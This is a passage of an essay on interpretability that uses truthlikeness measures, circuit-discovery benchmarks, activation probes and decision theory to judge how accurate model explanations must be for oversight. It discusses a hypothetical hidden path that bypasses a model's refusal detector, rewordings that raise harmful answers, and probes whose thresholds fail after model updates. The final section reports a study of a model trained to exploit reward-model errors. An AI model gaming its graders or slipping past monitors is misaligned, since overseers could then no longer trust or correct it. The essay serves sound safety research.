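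The usual reply is that people can estimate a quantity without observing it. Nobody can see a coin's exact tendency to land heads, but repeated tosses support a good estimate. In 1977 Niiniluoto proposed estimating truthlikeness in the same way, by averaging over the candidate truths:

expected truthlikeness of X = Σ P(Rᵢ | e) · TL(X, Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are the candidates, P(Rᵢ | e) is the probability of each on the evidence e, and TL(X, Rᵢ) is how close explanation X would be to the truth if Rᵢ were true.

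Suppose researchers studying the refusal model are sure that head 1 detects danger (A) and head 2 produces refusals (B). They give a probability of 0.7 to a second path around the danger signal (C) and 0.3 to there being none. Using average distances, where lower is better, the estimates are:

| Explanation | Distance if C is true | Distance if C is false | Expected distance | Probability of being true |
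|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and not C | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Silence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

"A and B" is certain, but "A, B and C" has a higher expected closeness to the truth. An explanation can have a probability of zero and still have a good expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out that everyone knows there aren't 7 planets, but no wrong whole number is closer to the truth than 7.

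The estimate depends on the measure. Under the average measure, leaving a claim out counts as an error of 0.5, while including it adds an expected error equal to the probability that it is false. Including a claim therefore lowers the expected error whenever the claim is more likely true than not. Under normalised min-sum with equal weights, adding C to "A and B" lowers the expected error only if C's probability is above 0.8. Researchers who are 70% sure of the second path should therefore assert it under the average measure but leave it open under min-sum.

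The formula also covers only the mechanisms someone has thought of. In simple languages that describe which kinds of things exist, expected truthlikeness approaches actual truthlikeness as evidence accumulates, as long as every existing kind is eventually observed. If a mechanism never becomes active during testing, the estimate can converge to the wrong value.

### When learning a truth makes a belief worse

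Collecting truths can't reliably replace estimating closeness, because learning something true can move a partly false belief further from the correct answer. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, when there are 8, and then learns that there are more than 7. This is true, but it leaves only 100, so the belief's average distance from the correct answer rises from 46.5 to 92.

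The believer would see this as progress. If 7 and 100 seemed equally likely at first, the expected distance was also 46.5 then, and it is now zero. Allowing for another value doesn't necessarily help. Someone who starts with a probability of 10% for 8, and 45% each for 7 and 100, ends up 82% sure of 100.

The same can happen in the refusal model. Suppose a researcher considers two possibilities equally likely. In the first, another part detects danger, but B and C are true. In the second, head 1 detects danger, but B and C are false. A sound interchange experiment then establishes that head 1 is the detector. This rules out the first possibility, where the proposed explanation has one mistake, and leaves the second, where it has two, so the average distance rises from 1.5 to 2.

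Adding a truth to a wholly true belief always counts as progress on Niiniluoto's min-sum measure, but researchers seldom know that everything they believe is true. A correct experimental result therefore does not by itself show that the overall explanation has improved.

### Scoring probabilities and scoring closeness

Expected truthlikeness is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. A scoring rule is used to assess probabilities once the truth is known. The best-known is the Brier score, which penalises a probability p by (v − p)², where v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

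The Brier score is proper, meaning that people expect their best score from reporting the probabilities they hold. Someone who is 70% sure of C expects a penalty of 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.3 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were |v − p| instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and still 0.3 for claiming certainty. This improper rule is the average measure extended to probabilities, so anyone graded by average distance has a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

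In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie (2019) argues that proper scoring rules conflict with closeness to the truth. The argument uses a principle called proximity, which says that if someone moves all their confidence to whichever possibility they are considering is closest to the truth, their score should not get worse. Suppose A, B and C are all true. One researcher is certain of "A, B and not C". Another is evenly split between that explanation and "A, C and not B". Each explanation contains one mistake, so proximity requires the certain researcher to score at least as well as the divided one. But the Brier penalty, added up over the three claims, is 1 for the certain researcher and only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the divided one.

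Oddie proves that, under a few further conditions such as a maximum penalty, the conflict remains even if some claims are given more weight than others. A proper rule of this kind must penalise a probability of one half by less than half the maximum, so splitting one's confidence evenly between two equally close falsehoods replaces some full penalties with pairs of smaller ones that add up to less.

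Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that proximity is too strong a requirement, because someone can value both closeness and spreading confidence evenly over false possibilities. Schoenfield shows that a version of the Brier score favours the closer set of beliefs when other things are equal, such as when two people differ only in which of two false possibilities gets the larger probability. This seems right for anyone who has to act on an explanation, since the divided researcher has a reason to test B and C before relying on them, while the certain one sees no need.

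Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a single score for both purposes, a Brier score with two changes. The score covers only mutually exclusive possibilities, which blocks a step in Oddie's proof. People also choose the weights after learning the truth, so that they can penalise confidence more heavily in possibilities further from the truth.

The proposal has serious drawbacks. To get the desired rankings, Mărginean gives the near misses in Oddie's example a weight of zero. Even then, certainty in one near miss only ties with an even split between two, although Mărginean wants the certainty to score better. Weights that depend on the truth can also make the score improper, as Oddie had warned. And nobody can set these weights without knowing the truth, so the score can't be used to grade an explanation of a model whose mechanism is unknown.

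For interpretability, it seems better to check researchers' probabilities with a proper scoring rule, wherever the answer eventually becomes known, and to grade the explanation separately with a likeness measure. Douven likewise argues in *Scoring in Context* that the right way to assess probabilities depends on context when some hypotheses can be closer to the truth than others.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

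Researchers can test a circuit-discovery method on networks they built around a mechanism they chose. How often the method succeeds on these networks helps them decide how much to trust the circuits it finds when the mechanism is unknown.

Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses it to build two networks that detect the letter "a" followed by "b". One program applies a single joint rule, while the other combines separate checks on the previous and current letters. The networks' outputs still match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters.

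Compiled networks are unrealistic, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero and features never share neurons. To get more realistic networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they made matching interchange interventions on the circuit and the network, and penalised the network when its output differed from the circuit's. They also altered parts of the network outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, a network can pass every matching intervention even though parts outside the circuit contribute to its output.

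Even in models with planted circuits, the true mechanism is not perfectly known. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activity of parts outside the circuits with averages or values from other inputs had almost no effect, but setting some of those parts to zero did. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider this method, zero ablation, unreliable.

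### Counting wrong connections

A circuit amounts to a list of yes-or-no claims, one for each connection in the network. To compare a discovered circuit D with a planted circuit T, an experimenter can count the connections that D wrongly includes and those it wrongly omits. Divided by the total number of connections K, this is

|D Δ T| / K,

where D Δ T is the set of connections that belong to one circuit but not the other. Niiniluoto uses the same formula, called the Clifford measure, for the distance between two descriptions of which kinds of things exist. It is a likeness measure in which each connection is an atomic claim.

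Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, and 20 of them form a planted circuit. A method finds 15 of the 20 and adds 5 wrong ones. It has missed 5 and wrongly added 5, so its distance from the planted circuit is 10/1,000 = 0.01. But an empty circuit has a distance of only 0.02, because nearly all connections are absent from both it and the planted circuit. The Jaccard index avoids this problem by dividing the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one. It gives the method 15/25 = 0.6 and the empty circuit 0.

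Some studies, such as *IBCircuit* (2026), instead report the proportion of true components found and the proportion of other components wrongly included. Most methods rank components by importance, so an experimenter can vary the cutoff and plot one proportion against the other. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen component of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen component outside it. This is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

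Gupta and colleagues used this area to compare five discovery methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, the search program that removes connections while keeping KL divergence low, did significantly better than every method except one, which carefully estimates each connection's effect from gradients. About 74% of the time, a randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen result from a method that learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons based mostly on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between these two methods.

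A simpler gradient method did badly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the planted networks have unusually small gradients, possibly as a result of their training. This weakens their claim that a method that fails on their benchmark will also fail on large models. Simple gradient estimates did quite well on several language-model tasks in the MIB benchmark.

### Does faithfulness find the planted circuit?

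Planted circuits also let researchers test whether faithfulness is a good guide to closeness. Geng and colleagues replaced some of the connections in ten InterpBench circuits with wrong ones, keeping the size the same. They then compared how often each altered circuit and its original gave the model's answer on fresh prompts.

When replacement values came from other prompts, the worse-performing circuit had the better faithfulness score in 0% to 9.3% of these pairs, depending on the task. Under zero ablation, the rate reached 77.2%. On one task, the rate was 71.7%, and those worse circuits matched the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average.

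Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable guide to these planted circuits when ablated activations are replaced with values from other inputs, but sometimes a very poor one when they are set to zero. This gap may be exaggerated, because the networks were trained with replacement values from other inputs and never with zeros. But it also appeared when Geng and colleagues altered a circuit for comparing years that had been found by hand in a pretrained model. In comparisons between the altered versions, the error rate was 4.4% with values from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros.

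### From planted circuits to trained models

Success on planted networks is only modest evidence of success on ordinary ones. When Gupta and colleagues removed the parts that ACDC had rejected, their InterpBench networks behaved more like normally trained transformers than compiled networks did. But each InterpBench network is very small and performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

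For trained language models, researchers usually compare discovered circuits with ones found by hand. *CircuitKIT* ran several methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Three related gradient methods had perfect patching scores but found only 60% to 67% of the heads in the hand-found circuit, with a Jaccard index of 0.43 to 0.50. Another method found none of the heads because 12 of its 15 choices were MLP layers, which the hand-found list doesn't include.

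These figures can't be read as error rates. *S^3martCirc* (2026) treats the hand-found circuit as the ground truth, but Gupta and colleagues point out that such circuits aren't completely faithful and may not be the ones the models use. If a method finds a head outside the hand-found circuit, either the method or that circuit could be wrong. Earlier research described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found that moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict faithfulness.

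### How much circuits vary with the sample

Without a trustworthy reference, researchers can still check whether a method keeps giving the same answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. A discovery method estimates each connection's average effect and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so small changes in the averages can change the circuit.

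In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a fast gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and running the whole search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The index was about 0.8 when the researchers instead generated fresh datasets or reworded the prompts.

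Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two versions of one method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. The circuits shared only 3 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet each circuit's answer differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts.

Variation of this kind limits how close the circuits can be to the true mechanism, even if nobody knows what that mechanism is. The two Llama circuits disagree about 32 connections. If there is one true circuit, every disagreement is a mistake in one of them, so at least one circuit has 16 or more mistakes. By the same reasoning, the bootstrapped circuits can't have an average Jaccard index above about 0.78 with any single target. The limit doesn't apply if several circuits are equally correct. Agreement between circuits also doesn't show that they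 are close to the truth, because a biased method can find the same wrong circuit every time.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap Jaccard index is above 0.8. Their own results may understate how stable circuit discovery can be. They tested one family of methods, and the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average, so many were poor circuits. Treating all connections as equally important could also hide a stable core of important ones.

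They also suggest reporting a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrap as a first approximation. This would supply the probabilities used in Niiniluoto's formula. If a connection appears in 80 of 100 circuits, including it adds 0.2 expected mistakes and omitting it adds 0.8. But the 80% measures how consistently the method chooses the connection, which may differ from the probability that it belongs in the true circuit. Researchers could check this on planted networks by counting how many of the connections chosen 80% of the time are in the true circuit.

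### Which evidence supports which claim

More data doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use three levels of causal claim to identify conclusions that go beyond their evidence. They illustrate the levels with refusal:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
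| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| On one jailbreak prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other inputs |

Ablating a circuit shows that the circuit affects the behaviour on the tested prompts, but doesn't show that the mechanism is located only in that circuit. A label that predicts when a feature is active is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what the feature causes.

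Joshi and colleagues call explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. Expected truthlikeness depends on the probability of each candidate, and evidence that is equally likely under two candidates leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If a researcher ran the refusal model on a million prompts that would not activate the second path, the probability of C would stay at 0.7. To improve the estimate, the researcher needs a prompt or an intervention whose result depends on whether the path exists.

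## How close must an explanation be for an oversight decision?

An oversight decision is a choice by the people responsible for an AI system, such as whether to release it or send one of its answers for review. How close an explanation must be to the model's real computation depends on whether the explanation's errors could change the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Two equally close explanations can differ completely on both, so no fixed distance is close enough for every decision.

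### Releasing a model with a second path

In the refusal model, the explanations "A" and "A, B and not C" both have an average distance of 1.0, but only "A" gives an engineer who believes it a reason to test for a second path.

Suppose that releasing a model with a second path costs 10,000, holding back a model without one costs 100, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability of a second path, releasing the model has an expected cost of 10,000p and holding it back has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). Releasing is cheaper only if

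p < 100 / 10,100 ≈ 0.99%.

The model has the path. The table shows what someone would do if they relied entirely on one explanation and treated the rows it leaves open as equally likely.

| Explanation | Average distance | Probability of a second path | Choice | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | Hold back | 0 |
| A, B and not C | 1.0 | 0% | Release | 10,000 |
| Silence | 1.5 | 50% | Hold back | 0 |
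| Not A, not B and C | 2.0 | 100% | Hold back | 0 |

The explanation with one mistake leads to the worst outcome, while the explanation with two mistakes and saying nothing both lead to the right choice. Giving C more weight in the distance would help, but a distance gives the same penalty for wrongly denying the path as for wrongly asserting it, and here one error is a hundred times as bad as the other. The ranking also depends on the decision. Northcott notes that even a true theory is more useful in some contexts than in others, and "A" would be more useful to someone repairing the detector than to someone deciding on release.

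The explanation with the highest expected truthlikeness can still lead to a bad decision. Under the average measure, a researcher who is 95% sure that there is no second path should add "not C" to the explanation, because it is much more likely to be true than false. But at that confidence, releasing the model has an expected loss of 500, against 95 for holding it back. Even at 99%, holding it back is slightly better. The people deciding therefore need the researcher's probability for C as well as the best-scoring explanation.

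### A limit on the loss from a wrong choice

There is a general guarantee for explanations that predict the value of each option. Let V(a) be the true value of option a and U(a) the value the explanation predicts, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Someone who picks the option b with the highest predicted value, when the best option is really a*, gets

V(b) ≥ U(b) − e ≥ U(a*) − e ≥ V(a*) − 2e.

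The outer steps hold because no prediction is off by more than e, and the middle step holds because the predicted value of b is at least as high as that of a*. The loss is therefore at most 2e, and it can be that large. For example, if two options are worth 60 and 40 and the explanation predicts 50 for both, e is 10 and choosing the worse option loses 20.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether an explanation is close enough. If every prediction is within e of the truth, an option whose predicted lead over every other option is more than 2e really is the best. Suppose an explanation predicts that one repair will prevent 300 units of harm and another 220. The lead is 80, so choosing the first repair is right as long as both predictions are off by less than 40.

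"A, B and not C" predicts that release will cause no loss when it will cause a loss of 10,000, so e is 10,000 and the guarantee is useless. We can't work out how large e is just from knowing that one claim in three is wrong.

Errors matter more when one choice leads to another, as when someone supervises an AI agent through a long task. Singh and Yee prove in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the total loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in valuing any situation and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The limit is 18e when γ is 0.9 and 198e when γ is 0.99.

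A version of the guarantee also covers causal abstraction, in which a simple model stands in for a detailed one. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use two simulators of an epidemic to choose which community to lock down. Let e be the largest error in the simple simulator's predictions, and s the largest distortion from translating outcomes into its terms. In the simple simulator, the truly best option then scores at most 2(s + e) below the top-scoring one. Decision-makers can therefore discard every option that falls further below the top score and test the rest in the detailed simulator. An engineer could use an explanation in the same way, to shortlist repairs before trying them on the network.

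The distortion s matters even when the predictions are perfect. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) prove in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* that the best action in a detailed model need not correspond to the best action in an exact abstraction of it, because the two models can attach different values to matching outcomes. For example, an explanation might correctly predict that the refusal model will answer 3% of dangerous requests after one repair and 2% after another. If the 3% are vague replies and the 2% are complete instructions, the second repair is worse, but an explanation that only distinguishes refusals from answers would still make it look better.

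### Why a small average error isn't enough

The guarantee needs a limit on the largest error, but most interpretability scores are averages. Suppose an explanation is used to predict the value of 100 options. The predictions are correct for 99 of them, which are each worth 100, but the last is predicted to be worth 200 and is really worth −800. The average error is only 10, but anyone who picks the option with the highest prediction gets 900 less than any other option would have given. Choosing this way tends to select options that the explanation overrates.

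Averages over inputs have a similar weakness. Suppose an explanation has an error of 10,000 on one request in 10,000 and no error on the rest. Its average error in testing is 1. If no kind of request is more than five times as common in real use as in testing, the average can't exceed 5. But an attacker who discovers which requests cause the error can send only those, raising the average to 10,000. A test average is useful when people can bound how much the inputs will differ from those in testing, which they can't do when an attacker chooses the inputs.

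Even ordinary rewording can change the inputs enough to affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

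### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a model passes 10,000 random tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. In general, if there are no failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

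A rate of 0.03% still allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. The model would have to pass 30 million tests to lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses. The limit applies only if real requests resemble the random tests.

Treating the limit as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad choices, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose an older model would fail 2,000 times in 10 million uses. Someone who treats the new model's limit of 3,000 failures as an estimate will keep the older one. But the new model's expected number of failures is only about 1,000 if every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, and about 500 under another standard starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge instead of such defaults, and a mechanistic explanation could supply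 some.

In the refusal model, suppose researchers start with a 70% probability that the second path exists, and know that if it does, it would cause a visible failure on one random prompt in 10,000. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probability is still 46%. Bringing it below the release threshold of 0.99% takes about 54,500 tests without a failure, or twice as many if the path would be active half as often.

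Testing each request once also misses failures, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

Sampling this heavily is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made rare failures more common and then corrected for having done so. They shifted the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and estimated the original model's rate as

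average of h(x) · P(x) / Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q(x) is the unsafe version's. This gave estimates of around one in 10,000 from just 500 samples.

Here a partial explanation of refusal is useful even if it isn't very close to the truth. If the shift captures only part of the mechanism, the corrected estimate is still right on average, as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. In practice, though, a poor shift could make some of those answers so unlikely that none of them appear in the samples, and the estimate would then probably be too low. This could hide a second path that the shift doesn't affect.

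Rates for individual requests can also help predict the worst request in a larger set. If 99.99% of requests have a failure rate below some level, the probability that at least one of 10,000 exceeds it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. For still rarer failures, plain sampling cannot estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

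### When a better explanation is worth its cost

Refining an explanation costs time and money. The Ramsey–Good theorem gives the condition for it to be worthwhile. Before seeing a result r, a decision-maker can compare the expected value of choosing after seeing it with that of choosing now:

Σ P(r) · maxₐ E[V(a) | r] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)].

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who sees the result can always ignore it. It is larger only if some possible result would change the choice. The information is worth at most the difference between the two sides, so researchers should gather it only if that difference outweighs the resources required. I. J. Good published the proof in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

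Suppose a decision about releasing a model relies on a test for the second path that never gives a false alarm but may miss the path. How useful the test is depends on how often it detects the path when it exists and how likely the path seemed before the test.

| Probability of a path before the test | Expected cost without a test | Worth of a test that detects 90% | Worth of a test that detects 99.9% | Worth of a perfect test |
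|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 0 | 23 | 30 |
| 2% | 98 | 78 | 97.8 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 9.99 | 10 |

Information is worth most when the decision is close. For someone who starts with a 70% probability that a path exists, the test that detects 90% of paths is worthless, because finding nothing lowers the probability only to 19% and the model stays unreleased either way. The same test is worth 78 to someone who starts at 2%, because finding nothing then justifies release.

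Researchers can also improve an explanation without helping a particular decision. Establishing which head detects danger would make the explanation of the refusal model more accurate, but it would affect the release decision only if it also changed the probability of a second path.

The theorem assumes that people have definite probabilities and revise them correctly. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for imprecise probabilities under the existing decision theories for them. This is a realistic worry for interpretability, because researchers may only be able to say that the probability of a hidden path is between 0.1% and 70%. Free information can also lead people to a worse choice if they overrate it, for example by treating a feature's label as proof of what the feature does.

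### Why no single ranking serves every decision

If one method of explaining models were better than another for every decision, people could rely on a single ranking. David Blackwell worked out when this is so. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) builds on a definition that counts one source of information as more informative than another if it allows decisions at least as good, however the outcomes are valued. Blackwell's theorem says that this holds exactly when someone could imitate the less informative source by randomly altering the other's output, without learning anything more about the subject.

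Neither test gives false alarms, so the one that detects 99.9% of second paths is better in this sense than the one that detects 90%. Anyone with the better test could imitate the worse one by ignoring about a tenth of its alarms at random.

Most pairs of methods have no such relation. Suppose a sensitive test detects 99.9% of paths but gives a false alarm on 30% of models without one, while a cautious test detects 90% and never gives a false alarm. We can compare their worth for the release decision and for the decision whether to take offline a model that hospitals already depend on. Taking the model offline needlessly has a loss of 10,000, and leaving a path in place until the next update has a loss of 100. The probability of a path is 70% in both cases.

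| Decision | Worth of the sensitive test | Worth of the cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new model | 14 | 0 |
| Take a model offline | 0 | 63 |

Only the sensitive test can be used to establish that a path is unlikely enough to release the model. The decision to take the model offline should rest on the cautious test, because only its alarms are safe to act on. A benchmark that combined the two tests' error rates into one score would mislead people making at least one of these decisions.

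Blackwell's theorem compares sources of information, such as methods that produce explanations, not individual explanations. But how individual explanations rank also depends on the decision, as the release example illustrates. We therefore have to base the requirements for an explanation on the decision it will inform.

### Release

A release decision needs a limit on the harm that omitted paths could cause. An accurate description of the main mechanism doesn't provide that limit, because a harmful path may contribute almost nothing on ordinary requests. Short explanations are especially risky because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. An attribution graph with a completeness of 0.9 doesn't provide the limit either, since a path that bypasses the danger signal could lie in the part the graph leaves unexplained.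 Compact proofs account for the worst case in what they omit, but so far they give useful guarantees only for very small models.

People can at least identify which omissions matter. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept that decision-makers rely on simplifications, but ask them to show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. They also ask decision-makers to keep a register of gaps in their understanding, recording how much they understand about each one and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, decision-makers have to close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

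The decision to release the refusal model depends on whether a second path exists, but it may not depend on how head 1 recognises danger, as long as it does so reliably. But the register wouldn't have helped the engineer who believed "A, B and not C", who saw no gap to record. Barrett and colleagues address this partly by having decision-makers challenge each claim and look for awkward facts that the case leaves out. They tried the method in a role play about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and haven't yet tested whether it measures a real decision-maker's understanding.

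### Flagging a case

To decide whether to send a request or an answer for human review, people need a signal with known error rates, but they don't need to know how the model produces its answer. If missing a dangerous answer is 50 times as bad as doing a review, they should review every case with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

A common signal is a probe on the model's activations, which flags anything that scores above a threshold. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect errors in tool calls (a model's requests to use outside software). At thresholds that caught 90% of the errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. If 2% of 10,000 calls are wrong, a probe that flags 34% of correct calls catches 180 errors and raises about 3,330 false alarms, so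 only about one flagged call in 20 is actually wrong.

Many studies report the area under the curve, which measures how well a probe ranks bad cases above good ones but not how well it performs at a particular threshold. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that the share of bad cases caught at a low false-alarm rate can matter more when monitoring is costly and the stakes are high.

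Error rates can also change when the model does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.0058, because an update can raise the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, which preserves their order but moves many harmless prompts across the threshold.

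A change in the probe's false-alarm rate after an update is fairly easy to detect and correct. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from stored harmless prompts. In their first set of updates, this caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on the area under the curve caught 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches. Measuring that requires prompts already known to be harmful. New kinds of request are harder to handle, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes robustness to such changes as a difficult problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

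### Tracing an incident

Someone investigating why a model gave a particular harmful answer needs an explanation that is accurate on that input, but it can leave out every mechanism that was inactive. If the second path carried the answer past the danger signal, "C" alone may be more useful than a detailed account of heads 1 and 2. The investigator can test this explanation by rerunning the same prompt with that path switched off.

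The rerun has to reproduce the incident, but a new random sample may not, since some harmful answers appear only once in thousands of samples. It is better to feed the recorded answer back in and measure how the intervention changes the probability of each recorded word. This can explain why the harmful answer was likely or unlikely, though chance may partly explain why it appeared that time.

Angell and colleagues' results on rewording suggest that the explanation may not hold even for a request that means nearly the same thing.

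### Checking a repair

To find out whether a repair worked, people need to compare the model before and after it. Errors that affect both measurements equally don't change the result of the comparison. If a score overstates the rate of harmful answers by 5 percentage points both times, the measured improvement is still correct.

Repairing the model can also change the explanation's error. If a probe raises fewer alarms after a repair, the model may have become safer, or its danger signal may have moved to where the probe no longer reads it. One of Shire and Kim's updates, for example, cut the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by at least half. Researchers therefore must recheck the probe on labelled cases, and rerun their interventions on the repaired model in case a backup component has taken over from the one they removed.

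Random tests are an inefficient way to check for rare failures. If a model failed once in 1,000 requests before the repair, even 3,000 tests without a failure only show that the new rate is unlikely to exceed 0.1%, which was the old rate. Researchers learn more per test by rerunning requests that caused failures before, along with rewordings of them. But these tests can't show whether the repair has caused new failures on other requests, so researchers need random tests too.

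### Can anyone measure these tolerances?

A serious objection is that people can't yet measure the errors that these requirements limit. Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can calculate e in practice, because that requires the true values that the approximation replaces. They describe a way to calculate an upper limit on e, but it requires knowing the payoffs and how each action changes the situation. Dyer and colleagues also concede that the error of their simple model may be unknown. The problem is worse for release decisions, because the limit has to cover paths that nobody has found.

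Interpretability research has no agreed way to estimate these errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that different methods use incompatible metrics and that the field lacks standard evaluations. It also describes the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested, and raises the question of whether other methods could work equally well for the same tasks. The answer affects the value of information, because an explanation is useful only for what it adds to the tests people would run anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that decision-makers still have only underdeveloped guidance on how to use the results of risk analyses in the safety case for a release.

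The objection is much weaker for the other decisions. People can measure a probe's error rates on labelled cases, compare a model before and after a repair, and rerun an incident with one component altered. These measurements also have errors, but more testing can reduce them.

With the losses assumed here, a confirmed second path is enough reason to hold a model back from release, even if the rest of the explanation is poor. Failing to find a second path justifies release only if it lowers the probability that one exists to below 1%. To estimate that probability, researchers need to know how often their methods miss paths that exist.

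## What part has interpretability evidence played in real oversight decisions?

AI companies have used interpretability mainly to diagnose and monitor models, alongside tests of what the models write and do. There is little public evidence that it has changed a decision to release a model. The best figures on how often investigators miss a hidden problem come from experiments in which researchers planted the problem.

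### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe an auditing game in which teams investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing such errors, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high grades.

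Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data.

The internal evidence was useful, though far from a complete explanation. A feature that is active on text about pleasing graders gives an auditor a lead to check with prompts or training documents. Nobody had to find the circuit that produced the behaviour. But the game doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. No release decision depended on the result, since Anthropic had built the model for the experiment.

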